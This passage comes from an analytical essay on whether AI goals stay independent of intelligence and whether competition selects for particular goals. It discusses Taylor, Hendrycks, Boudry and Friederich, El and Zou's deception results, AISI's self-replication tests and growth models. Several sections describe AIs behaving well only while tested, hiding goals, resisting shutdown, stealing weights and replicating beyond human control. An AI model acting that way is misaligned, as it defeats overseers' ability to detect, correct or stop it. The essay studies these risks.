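Suppose an AI starts with Newtonian physics, and its final goal is to have as many lamps as possible flash at the same moment. It sets up lamps around several stars, then discovers relativity. Two lamps a light year apart may flash together according to clocks beside them. But for the crew of a ship flying from one towards the other at a tenth of the speed of light, they flash about 37 days apart, even after the crew allow for the time the light takes to arrive. Both measurements are correct. The AI's goal doesn't specify whose clocks to use, and without that, "at the same moment" has no definite meaning for distant events.

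The AI could go by the clocks in the factory where it started, or by the average motion of the stars in its galaxy, which would give a slightly different timetable. Or it could count only flashes that every possible observer would agree were simultaneous. Those flashes would have to happen in the same place, so the AI would have to dismantle its network and pack its lamps as close together as possible. These were all the same goal under the old physics, and the AI's earlier goals don't determine which one to adopt now.

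Its goal has changed because it became better at physics, so the goal was not independent of its intelligence. But physics did not determine the new goal either. Every repair is still about lamps, and an AI that had started with a goal about staples would have ended up with a different one. Taylor calls this partial dependence of goals on intelligence "oblique".

Most learning is less disruptive than this. When a paperclip maximiser discovers that steel is iron with a little carbon in it, the new picture agrees with the old one and adds detail, so its goal carries over. Taylor argues that the great changes in physics did more than add detail. She compares them to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways, so that the old floor plan fits the new one only if you warp it. An agent would likewise have to warp its old picture of the world to fit the new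 one, and different ways of doing so would give it different goals.

One reader of Taylor's post replied that there may still be a general method of carrying goals from any ontology to any other, and that her failure to find a satisfactory one is very weak evidence that none exists. Taylor says she would change her mind about this argument if someone produced such a method. Another reader defended the weak form of the thesis, that an agent of any intelligence should be able to acquire any coherent goal framed in concepts close to reality, by some path of learning. That seems right and fits the example, since a very intelligent agent could have any of the repaired lamp goals. The argument instead challenges the expectation that a particular agent will keep its original goal unaltered as it becomes very intelligent.

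Taylor roughly guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, which is nearly Land's diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what question she is answering. The reader who defended the weak form suspected 60 degrees. Nobody has a way of measuring the angle, so these numbers are best taken as expressions of each person's general leaning.

### Change without a direction

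Greater intelligence does affect goals in one respect, by making preferences more consistent, since an agent that would pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started can be exploited. But consistency is a weak requirement, which an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples can both meet.

Taylor uses logical induction as a model of change without a common endpoint. Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. It works like a betting market in which programs bet on statements and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them, so the prover never settles bets on them. The algorithm still adjusts its probabilities for these statements as it finds connections to other statements, but the probabilities need not reach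 any particular value. Two versions of the algorithm could run forever and end up with different probabilities for the same statement.

That is a model of belief, and Taylor needs a further step to apply it to goals. She observes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of belief and desire. Someone who thinks rain and sunshine equally likely will make the same choices as someone who thinks rain twice as likely but cares half as much about what happens when it rains. She argues that if an observer can trade belief against desire in this way, beliefs are unlikely to change with intelligence while values stay fixed. She considers this weaker than her argument from consistency. A defender of orthogonality could answer that an agent has a fixed part, which holds its goals and some basic assumptions, and a separate part that learns. Taylor doubts that real minds divide so neatly, but she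 offers no proof.

The 2026 essay accepts Taylor's case and then claims that "the mess has a direction", towards more intelligence. Her arguments don't establish that direction. When the lamp AI discovers relativity, it could give up lamps and devote itself to physics, but relativity gives it no more reason to do this than to go by the factory clocks. Land would have to explain why agents whose concepts break tend to fall back on the basic drives, or why those that do come to outnumber the rest.

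Selection might provide the second reason, and Taylor's view helps Land somewhat here. One difficulty for the selection argument was that if AIs guard their goals, competition would have little variation in goals to select from. But if concepts break as agents learn, even an AI that carefully guards its goals has to choose how to repair the concepts they depend on, and copies of it that learned physics in different places might choose differently. Competition would then have new goals to select from, even without copying errors.

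Besides variation, Land's argument needs the repairs to differ in fitness, and in the direction that supports his conclusion. A patient AI that kept to the factory clocks would fall behind one that had given up lamps altogether only if holding on to the goal slowed it down.

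## Do AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection?

Every version of the argument so far has relied on imagined machines. Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differences in fitness can be used to test whether selection acts on real ones. Existing AI systems meet these conditions fairly easily, as even the main critics of the evolutionary case accept. But meeting them doesn't determine which traits selection favors. Dogs and wolves both meet them, and selection has made dogs very different from wolves.

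### Hendrycks's case for selfish machines

In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems meet all three conditions and that the results will be dangerous. He expects variation because people want AIs for different jobs, and because he thinks many capable systems will appear gradually, rather than one suddenly leaving the rest behind. The second condition, which he calls retention, is met when developers adapt earlier models, and even a company that trains a new model from scratch reuses old architectures and data. AIs may also one day design or imitate other AIs. Fitness differs because people adopt and copy some systems more than others.

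In *The Selfish Machine*, a blog post about a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich, Boudry (2025) illustrates the conditions with well-known models. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini differ from one another, GPT-2 led to GPT-3, and the market discards models that do badly. Boudry, a critic of Hendrycks, agrees with him that AI systems meet these conditions.

They disagree about Hendrycks's next claim, that selfish traits will spread. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions that kill other males' cubs, for example, leave more cubs of their own even if they feel no malice. Among AIs, he compares a system ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. He also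 compares a system that is easy to switch off with one that a company has built into its daily work. In both cases the more worrying system is more likely to stay in use.

Hendrycks thinks competition will make this worse. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so people will hand over more decisions to AIs, eventually including the design of the next AIs. He doubts that the usual evolutionary reasons for kindness will protect people. Animals may help others that can return the favour, but people would have little to offer an AI far more capable than themselves. Animals also help their relatives, which carry many of the same genes, but people and AIs are not related in this way.

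None of this makes intelligence a final goal. On Omohundro's reasoning, a paperclip maximiser might use deception, power-seeking and self-preservation to make more paperclips. Hendrycks says in an appendix that a paperclip maximiser would not be very fit among AIs without such a senseless obsession, but he doesn't develop the point. Even if he is right about selfishness, a population of selfish AIs could have many different final goals.

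### What is it that evolves?

Several things in the AI industry multiply, change and die out, and some could preserve a goal across generations better than others.

- The weights of a single model, meaning the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Anyone with the file can copy them exactly, so every copy has whatever final goal the original had. But identical copies give selection nothing to choose between until someone changes one of them.
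- A family of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means giving an existing model some further training, usually for a narrower purpose. The new model starts from its parent's weights and ends up somewhat different, which makes this the closest thing to biological descent.
- A component, such as a training method or a data set. Components spread quickly between rivals, but a training method doesn't want anything.
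- A firm, or one of its product lines. A firm can train its next model from scratch, and then no weights pass from the old model to the new one. A final goal would reappear only if the same sort of data and training happened to produce it again.

Selection among firms could therefore be strong without changing final goals much. For example, a firm might fail because of its debts, and a model with an unusual goal might go out of use as a result.

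Models differ in how many descendants they leave, and this is easiest to study in families of fine-tuned models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and includes family trees for those with recorded parents. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and has 147 members over five generations. Five of the IBM model's eighteen children were fine-tuned versions, and the other thirteen were compressed copies that need less memory. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own.

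To measure inheritance, the researchers compared the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, language and task. They call these labels the model's DNA, but the analogy is loose because the labels don't describe the model's weights, behaviour or goals. Models in the same family had more similar labels than models picked at random. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, the reverse of what random mutation would produce. If each child copied its parent with a few random errors, two siblings would differ by both sets of errors, while each would differ from the parent only by its own.

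Models derived from other models tend to change in the same direction. Parent and child had different licences in about 15 per cent of 320,065 cases, with a drift from restrictive commercial licences towards more permissive ones, even where the change might breach the parent's terms. The task changed in 23 per cent of cases. Fine-tuned models supported fewer languages than their parents and drifted towards English. Their documentation was about half as long, and about 30 per cent of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

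Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure from the market or the habits of developers may explain these trends. That is plausible, but a trend of this kind isn't necessarily natural selection. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change that Hendrycks cites, separates two causes:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is a model's trait, *w* is its number of offspring, Δ*z* is the average difference in the trait between its offspring and itself, and a bar marks the average over all parents. The first term is selection, which occurs when models with the trait have more offspring than models without it. The second term is change that happens while someone makes the offspring.

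Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all models have a permissive licence, the rest have a restrictive one, and every model has two children. A fifth of the children of restrictively licensed models switch to a permissive licence, and a twentieth of the children of permissively licensed models switch to a restrictive one. In the next generation, 57.5 per cent of models have a permissive licence, although models had the same number of children under either licence. The first term is therefore zero, and the second accounts for the whole change.

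The drifts on Hugging Face are differences between parents and children, so they belong to the second term and don't show which inherited traits lead a model to have more descendants. Goals can change in the same way. If developers push every new model towards obedience, models will become more obedient even if obedient ones have no more descendants than others. A strong enough push could outweigh selection for something else.

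### Dogs, wolves and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which works like a graph whose axes measure features of an evolving population, such as how accurately its members copy themselves or how much their success depends on their own qualities. Typical cases of natural selection lie near one corner, and marginal ones lie further away. The marginal cases include most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but never mutate, and empires, which grow at different rates but have no offspring.

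Boudry and Friederich place AI well away from the typical cases of natural selection. Improvements pass from one line of models to another, and engineers can redesign a system in one leap, whereas wild populations mostly change in small steps. Engineers also have some idea what a change will do before they make it. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people choose which systems continue, and do so for their own purposes.

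Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. His three conditions cover any process in which some variants reproduce more than others, including dog breeding, but his prediction of selfishness relies on what happens when nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Hendrycks sets the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology, and Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether the conditions hold. But it greatly affects what evolves, as the differences between spaniels and wolves show.

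Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so their domestication is incomplete. Breeders have selected many dogs for gentleness, and owners often kill a dog that attacks someone or stop it from breeding. By this standard, current AI models are domesticated too. People decide which models to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system need not be safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AIs for their skill at killing.

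Boudry and Friederich also discuss a looser sense of "selfish" that applies even to pets. Cocker spaniel genes have spread because people like floppy ears, so one could describe the genes as cunningly manipulating breeders. They find this description gratuitous because the breeders' preferences fully explain the spread. Their point also shows a danger in Hendrycks's definition. If a billion people use an assistant because it is polite, it has spread its information very effectively, but that spread is no reason to fear it.

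### What a breeder can see

The comparison with dogs has a weakness. As Darwin wrote in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder who keeps the puppies that don't bite will get dogs that don't bite while the breeder is watching. That is mostly good enough with dogs, because a dog doesn't know when it is being tested, but a capable AI might know and behave well only during the test.

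Hendrycks argues that AIs able to hide their bad behaviour are less likely to be switched off, so hiding it will become more common. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, which makes the argument close to circular. They add that in a truly Darwinian process, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

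The charge of circularity is weak. An explanation based on selection only has to show how a trait spread, not how it first appeared, and training might give a few systems such motives by accident. The other reply is better, but its strength depends on how well developers can find what they are looking for.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose selfish systems would leave 10 per cent more copies per generation than docile ones, and developers delete a fraction *q* of the selfish ones before they spread. Docile systems gain ground when

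1 > 1.1 × (1 − *q*)

which holds when *q* is above about 9 per cent. Even a crude test would keep selfishness down if developers applied it every time. But the selfish systems that pass are the ones whose selfishness the test misses. If they pass on this ability to escape notice, and developers catch only 2 per cent of their descendants, that type grows by nearly 8 per cent a generation relative to the docile systems. In about nine generations it doubles relative to them.

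*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a more careful model that also has a threshold. In this model, a line of AIs that benefits people reproduces less in the short term but improves people's ability to support and restore AI systems. Selection favours this behaviour only if people direct their help accurately enough towards the AIs that show it and those AIs continue to depend on the help. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours none of it, even among AIs that cannot restore themselves.

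Boudry and Friederich also set aside Omohundro's basic drives. If those drives are real, a system might protect itself even if selection had never favoured selfishness, and developers would be like people breeding from wolves, starting with something that may already be self-protective. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which restates the case for domestication, treats the reasoning behind the drives as contested and natural selection as the proven source of selfish creatures. Domestication has limits even after thousands of years. Boudry points out that cattle, sheep and pigs still resist slaughter.

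### When customers do the selecting

A breeder can work without rivals, but AI companies compete, and competition can lead to results that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer this worry with the history of other dangerous technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines were competing for passengers, partly because passengers wanted safety and partly because governments regulated it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has more uses and is harder to understand, but they don't see why either difference would lead to selfishness.

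Aviation is a favourable example, though, because passengers are among the first to suffer when an airline cuts corners. A company that uses a dishonest AI to sell its products might profit while its customers and honest rivals are harmed. Competition might also fail to favour safety in war. Hendrycks imagines leaders who will certainly lose a war unless they give their AIs more autonomy, and who face a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they do. Boudry argues that no country would want an AI that might turn on its makers. That is probably true, but leaders who don't want such an AI might still accept the risk to avoid certain defeat.

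In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how language models change when an audience selects among their outputs. They used two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, and twenty simulated readers, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. This is selection on a very small scale, since readers choose between two variants and the later model resembles the one they preferred.

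The 6.3 per cent rise in sales and the 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, although summaries of the results usually pair them. The table gives figures for sales and deceptive marketing from the same method, text feedback. Another language model judged whether each message misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
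|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Some of the increases were small. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in a thousand to 26, but Qwen's posts containing disinformation almost tripled. Greater success did not consistently go with more deception. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

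The simulated readers were a reasonable guide to real ones in the one case El and Zou checked. People read pairs of sales texts, one by the trained version of Llama and one by the untrained version, and preferred the trained version's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent).

Boudry and Friederich could accept all this, since the readers did the selecting and got messages they preferred. But it weakens the reassuring part of their argument, which depends on people rewarding the qualities they would want if they knew the facts. A reader who likes a pitch that describes a watch case as silicone may not know that the maker never said so. The experiment doesn't support all of Hendrycks's case either. The models didn't reproduce or compete for resources of their own, and a habit of exaggerating in sales pitches is very different from a desire for power.

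### If AIs went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AIs copy themselves without human supervision and compete over many generations for computing power and money. They would expect the survivors of this competition to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call such AIs feral, like farm animals that escape and choose their own mates.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the skills this would require. Its *RepliBench* has 86 tasks, which cover obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights, copying a model onto new machines and keeping it running there. The five leading models in the original study succeeded at many of the tasks but posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. They could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies.

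UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses results from the third quarter of 2025, found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. The results may understate what current models can do, because models have become more capable since then. They may also overstate it because, as UK AISI acknowledges, a model that passes every task separately might still fail to combine the steps.

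Even a model that did spread across the internet would not start to evolve until its copies began to differ.

Boudry and Friederich think that even AIs beyond human control might escape blind selection, because intelligent systems could plan their own evolution. That seems right for a single AI with no rivals. But if a thousand AIs each planned their own successors, their planning wouldn't decide which of them succeeded, just as many companies go bankrupt despite planning. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) starts from a similar idea. It predicts that people will at first decide which lines of AIs receive computing power, but that later AIs will inherit traits from whichever earlier ones were best at designing and spreading their descendants. Berglas and Land have something like this second stage in mind.

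### What people reward now

At present, people mostly keep AI systems that are useful, cheap, and liked by users, and that score well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that selection for usefulness makes AIs submissive, or even sycophantic. On this view, AIs agreeing with people's worst ideas is a greater danger than AIs wanting to rule people.

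That may describe how the systems behave, but most of these rewards have little to do with the goals a system pursues for their own sake. A low price reflects efficient chips and software. A high benchmark score reflects ability, so selection for high scores supports the modest claim that competition favours capable systems. Approval is more closely tied to goals, but people can punish a goal only if it shows in an AI's behaviour.

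Suppose three AI assistants each book a train ticket. The first has the goal of pleasing its user. The second has the goal of making paperclips, and predicts that it will be deleted if it books the wrong train. The third has no lasting goal and carries out the request. If all three buy the right ticket for the same price, users have no reason to prefer one over another, and all three can spread equally well.

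A fourth assistant that pursued intelligence for its own sake would spread no faster than these. If it used some of its users' paid computing time to study mathematics, it would be slower and more expensive than the others, and its users would switch to one of them.

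## Would an AI that wants intelligence outcompete one with a fixed goal?

Customers who want a train ticket have no reason to favour an AI that loves intelligence, but the outcome might be different if AIs competed directly for hardware and energy. A commenter on *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* imagined a paperclip maximiser sharing the world with an AI that wants only to become as powerful and widespread as possible. The paperclip maximiser "must split its exponential growth" between gaining power and making paperclips, while its rival puts everything into power. The commenter couldn't see how the paperclip maximiser would ever keep up.

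Another commenter replied that this is a problem only for an impatient paperclip maximiser. One that cares enough about future paperclips can delay making any, put all its resources into growth and keep pace with its rival. The two AIs would also have to appear at almost the same time, since one with a head start would try to eliminate the other. The reply distinguishes what an AI wants from how soon it wants it, and a simple growth model shows how much the timing matters.

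### What early paperclips cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AIs start with equal resources. The power-seeker reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10 per cent a period. The paperclip maximiser spends a tenth of its growth on paperclips, so it grows by 9 per cent. After 500 periods the power-seeker is larger by a factor of

(1.10 / 1.09)^500 ≈ 96

and the paperclip maximiser's share of their combined resources has fallen from half to about 1 per cent.

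If the paperclip maximiser instead saves all its resources until the competition is over, the two AIs stay equal in size. Competition therefore selects against making paperclips early, but not against the goal of making them.

Waiting also produces more paperclips. If a patient and an impatient maximiser both turn everything they own into paperclips when the race ends, the patient one ends up with about 87 times as many, even counting those the impatient one made along the way. An AI that cares only about the final total therefore loses nothing by behaving like a power-seeker for 500 periods.

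The same arithmetic gives a general rule. A type's log growth rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it grows in one period, and *s* is the difference between the log growth rates of two types. For growth of 10 and 9 per cent, *s* = ln 1.10 − ln 1.09 ≈ 0.0091. The logarithm of the ratio between the two types rises by *s* every period. When the slower type falls from half of the population to 1 per cent, the ratio goes from 1 to 99. Since ln 99 is about 4.6, the fall takes about

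4.6 / *s* periods.

| Difference in log growth rate (*s*) | Periods for the slower type to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.0091 (10% against 9% growth) | about 500 |
| 0.001 | about 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | about 46,000 |
| 0 | never |

The rule applies only if *s* stays constant. If a handicap shrinks as the AIs grow, the slower type may never fall to 1 per cent.

### How patient an AI has to be

An AI discounts the future if it prefers a paperclip now to a paperclip later. If resources grow by 10 per cent each period, the resources for one paperclip today will make 1.1 paperclips next period. The AI should therefore wait if it values a paperclip next period at more than 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, of a paperclip today.

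The commenter who defended the patient maximiser gave the example of an AI that values one paperclip today as much as two in 100 years. That is a discount rate of about 0.7 per cent a year. If its resources could grow by 10 per cent a year, this AI would save everything and start making paperclips only when growth fell below 0.7 per cent.

Power-seekers can be impatient too. The same commenter described an AI that values a 25 per cent chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50 per cent chance tomorrow. It would take reckless gambles, and the commenter expected the patient paperclip maximiser to beat it in most cases. An AI that wanted intelligence might also be impatient. If it diverted a tenth of its growth to beautiful mathematics with no practical use, it would fall behind a patient paperclip maximiser, just as an impatient maximiser falls behind a power-seeker.

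Selection could even produce patience among paperclip maximisers. The commenter who started the exchange suggested elsewhere in the thread that a paperclip AI might have several values, such as making paperclips now and making sure there are many later. If its copies weighted these values differently, those that cared more about later would grow faster. After many generations the survivors would be very patient but would still want paperclips.

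A patient maximiser has to decide when to stop waiting. If it always has a rival to fear and always has more to gain by growing, it will never make a paperclip. It will survive with its goal intact, but the goal will have no effect on the world. It can make paperclips only if it runs out of room to grow, reaches an agreement with its rivals, or can defend itself with a small share of its resources and use the rest for paperclips.

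Danger makes waiting less attractive. Suppose that in each period there is a probability *h* that a rival destroys the maximiser before it has made anything. Waiting another period then pays only if

1.1 × (1 − *h*) > 1

which means that *h* must be below about 9 per cent. If the danger is greater than that, a maximiser that wants as many paperclips as possible should make them at once.

An AI that wants intelligence for its own sake has less reason to stop competing and spend its resources on its final goal, because designing a better algorithm in order to compete already gives it some of what it wants. If the world were dangerous enough, paperclip maximisers might spend their resources on paperclips and stop competing, while AIs that wanted intelligence carried on. Wanting intelligence would then be a competitive advantage, as Land's argument requires.

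But this advantage depends on the maximiser having a reason to drop out. If it wanted its paperclips to last and rivals would melt them down for steel, it would gain nothing by making them early. An AI that wanted growth for its own sake would also have a larger advantage than one that wanted intelligence. Seizing a rival's power station might make an AI larger without making it more intelligent, and only the AI that wanted growth would value that in itself.

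### Stealing a rival's strategy

The patient maximiser keeps up by copying its most successful rival and pursuing its own goal later. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) discusses a more general form of this idea. The assumption is that a good plan for shaping the distant future can be turned into an equally good plan for gaining flexible influence, meaning resources and power that can later serve almost any purpose. If this is true, no final goal puts an AI at a competitive disadvantage.

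The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, having an extra mark on the board never hurts. Suppose the player who goes second had a method that always won. The first player could make any mark, pretend it wasn't there, and use the same method. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the method can't exist. The proof doesn't tell the first player how to play. Similarly, Christiano's assumption requires only that an equally good plan be available to an AI, not that it copy another AI's every move.

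In noughts and crosses, the players have the same moves available and want exactly opposite results. Perhaps neither is true of AIs, and Christiano himself was interested in how the assumption could fail.

Many of the possible failures would hurt AIs with good intentions. An AI that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a rival that does both. If the most effective plan causes great suffering, an AI that cares about suffering will have to choose a different one. An AI that looks after people has to protect their fragile bodies, and if it needs their approval for every action, it can't use plans too complicated for them to understand. The commenter who doubted the paperclip maximiser's chances realised that the same reasoning applied to an AI friendly to people, because limits on how its values could change must slow its growth somewhat.

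However, these handicaps don't give an AI that wants intelligence an advantage over a paperclip maximiser, which has no scruples about lying and nobody to protect. If being ruthless helps an AI win, a paperclip maximiser can be as ruthless as any other AI.

Goal drift, the unchosen change of an AI's goals over time or across copies, is a more serious problem for the claim that an AI that wants intelligence would outcompete one with a fixed goal. An AI that doesn't care what its successors want can use the resources its rivals devote to preventing drift for something else. The paperclip maximiser does care, but an AI that wants as much intelligence as possible should care too, since its successors might come to want staples or simply to be large. An AI indifferent to drift would have an advantage over both.

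An AI that wants intelligence might be better at persuading others than one with a fixed goal. People and other AIs may be more willing to help an AI that wants to understand the universe than one that wants to turn it into paperclips. A paperclip maximiser could hide its goal until the competition was over, but hiding it would take effort and might fail. The size of the advantage in persuasion would depend on how well AIs could detect one another's goals.

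How much an AI values its rivals' success can also affect who wins. In a small game adapted from an online discussion of the strategy-stealing assumption, two AIs, A and B, each value their own victory at 3 and the ruin of both at 0. A values B's victory at 2, because A would then get some of what it wants, but B values A's victory at 0.

A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both AIs. If A passes, B has the same three choices. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

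If B gets a turn, it will press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 that it can expect from passing. A can foresee this, so its own choices are worth:

- 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 if it presses the button
- 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes and B presses
- 2 if it surrenders

A therefore surrenders, even though it had the first move and the same button.

If two AIs both wanted intelligence, but A valued it wherever it existed and B valued only its own, B would win, because only A would see any good in its rival's victory. A paperclip maximiser would normally be in B's position, since it could expect no paperclips from anyone else's victory. It might therefore beat an AI that valued intelligence everywhere, if that AI saw some good in a rival that would think for a billion years before making its first paperclip.

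### Locusts

Some writers on the long-term future worry most about a "locust", an AI that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust can consume everything it gathers, while a paperclip maximiser has to save some of its resources for later use.

Suppose AIs are spreading from galaxy to galaxy, and can send their next probes 1 per cent faster by burning most of the matter in a galaxy. The locust will burn it, but the paperclip maximiser would rather make it into paperclips. The maximiser could burn its galaxies too, but then it would have little left to make paperclips from at the end.

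An AI that wants intelligence faces the same dilemma. It needs matter for computers and energy to run them, and it can't think with a galaxy that it has burned. If burning galaxies wins the race, the locust will beat the intelligence-seeker and the paperclip maximiser for the same reason. The existence of locusts would refute the strategy-stealing assumption without supporting Land, because locusts want growth and would sacrifice intelligence to get it. (They might still need a good deal of intelligence as a means.)

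A race between the intelligence-seeker and the paperclip maximiser alone could also become wasteful. Each might burn galaxies for fear that the other would get ahead. But both would prefer to burn less, so both could gain from an agreement to slow down, provided that each could check that the other kept to it. A locust would refuse such an agreement because it wants to burn resources.

It is less clear how much the extra 1 per cent of speed is worth. Suppose that the locust's probes travel at 90.9 per cent of the speed of light and everyone else's at 90 per cent, and ignore the expansion of the universe. The result depends on where the AIs start:

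- If they start from the same place, the locust will reach a galaxy a billion light years away about 11 million years before its rival. If whoever arrives first can keep the galaxy, the locust will get every galaxy that both are trying to reach.
- If they start on opposite sides of an empty region and set out at the same time, they will meet near the middle. The locust will have covered 50.25 per cent of the distance between them.
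- If they spread in separate regions and never meet, the locust will fill about 3 per cent more space than its rival.

When the AIs spread through separate regions, the 3 per cent advantage never grows. The 4.6/*s* rule applies to exponential growth, in which a small difference compounds. An AI that spreads through space at a constant speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time, so a slightly faster rival stays larger by the same factor. This kind of competition wouldn't eliminate the slower AI, however long it lasted, unless the faster one could attack and defeat it.

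Defence may be easier than attack, because distances in space are so great that an attack takes a long time to arrive and a lot of resources to send. An AI that reached a galaxy first could use a small part of its resources for defence, and an attacker would then need far more to remove it. One participant in an online discussion of locusts put the probability that defence has the advantage at about 80 per cent. On that view, taking no precautions against locusts would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

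These figures are guesses. The same participant cautioned that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, so an AI that wanted to be safe would have to build less efficient ones. Some weapons might also destroy far more than an attacker could capture, such as by making stars explode. The most extreme weapon would collapse empty space itself into a different state and leave nothing to consume, so a locust that wanted to consume resources would have little use for it.

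If defence is easy enough, a patient paperclip maximiser can stop waiting while its rivals are still growing elsewhere. It can keep enough defences to hold its galaxies and turn the rest of their matter into paperclips. An intelligence-seeker could protect its computers in the same way. Both goals would survive, although neither AI would be the fastest-growing type.

If defence is difficult, others would have to stop locusts before they became powerful. They could ban the creation of AIs with such goals, or limit how fast any AI may reproduce, arm itself or settle new galaxies. These measures would require intrusive control over a very long time. Anyone powerful enough to enforce them might turn out to be a tyrant, or might protect the existing order so well that nobody could learn or try anything new. The enforcers would also have to watch for gradual changes in the goals of AIs that didn't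 start as locusts, because an AI that came to value power a little for its own sake might gain a small advantage. And a civilisation that limited its own growth could be at a disadvantage if it met locusts from elsewhere.

The bans might work, and AIs that wanted intelligence might then flourish. But they would flourish because someone had excluded their stronger competitors, so their success would be no evidence that competition selects for wanting intelligence.

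Land ranks the improvement of intelligence above the other drives on his list, including resource acquisition. This separates his preferred AI from the locust, although a defender of Land might say the two are close enough because the locust wants the means of success for their own sake. If Land's preferred AI had to choose between a project that would make it much more intelligent and one that would make it grow faster, it should choose intelligence. In a contest decided by growth, it would lose to an AI that chose to grow faster.

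### Does a fixed goal cost anything to keep?

So far the patient maximiser has carried its goal through the race for nothing. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that this is unrealistic. According to the essay, a paperclip maximiser that wants to win has to do at least five things:

- Learn enough science and strategy to defeat its rivals.
- Keep its idea of a paperclip coherent while its picture of the world changes completely.
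- Go on valuing paperclips after it discovers that it does so only because of an accident in its training.
- Turn down changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable.
- Defend its future against rivals that pursue general power directly.

Any serious competitor has to learn science and defend itself, so these two tasks don't put the paperclip maximiser at a disadvantage. The other three tasks come from keeping a goal. The essay concentrates on translation, the work of connecting "paperclip", an everyday human idea about bent wire, to whatever the world is made of according to the AI's most advanced physics. The essay accepts that a maximiser could do this work, but argues that in a ruthless race it may lose to an AI that doesn't have to.

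The essay doesn't estimate how much slower the maximiser would grow. Suppose its log growth rate is lower by 0.0001, about a thousandth of the rate for an AI that grows by 10 per cent a period. By the rule above, the maximiser would fall from half of the population to 1 per cent in about 46,000 periods. If a period is a year, other events would have plenty of time to decide the outcome first. If AIs could grow by 10 per cent a day, 46,000 periods would be only 126 years, though an AI growing that fast would soon run out of matter.

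A cost this small can therefore matter, but only if it grows in step with the AI. Some costs don't. Suppose that a maximiser and its rival both start with 100 machines and grow by 10 per cent a period, and that the maximiser gives up one machine every period to pay for translation. After *n* periods it has

90 × 1.1^*n* + 10

machines, and its rival has 100 × 1.1^*n*. The maximiser falls to about 90 per cent of its rival's size and stays there, even after a million periods. The cost acts as a single loss at the start, and selection never removes the maximiser.

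Which of these cases is closer to the truth depends on how a large AI would use its goal. If every copy had to check every decision against an up-to-date definition of a paperclip, the effort required would rise with the number of copies. But one group of copies could work out the definition and send it to all the others, and then the effort might hardly rise.

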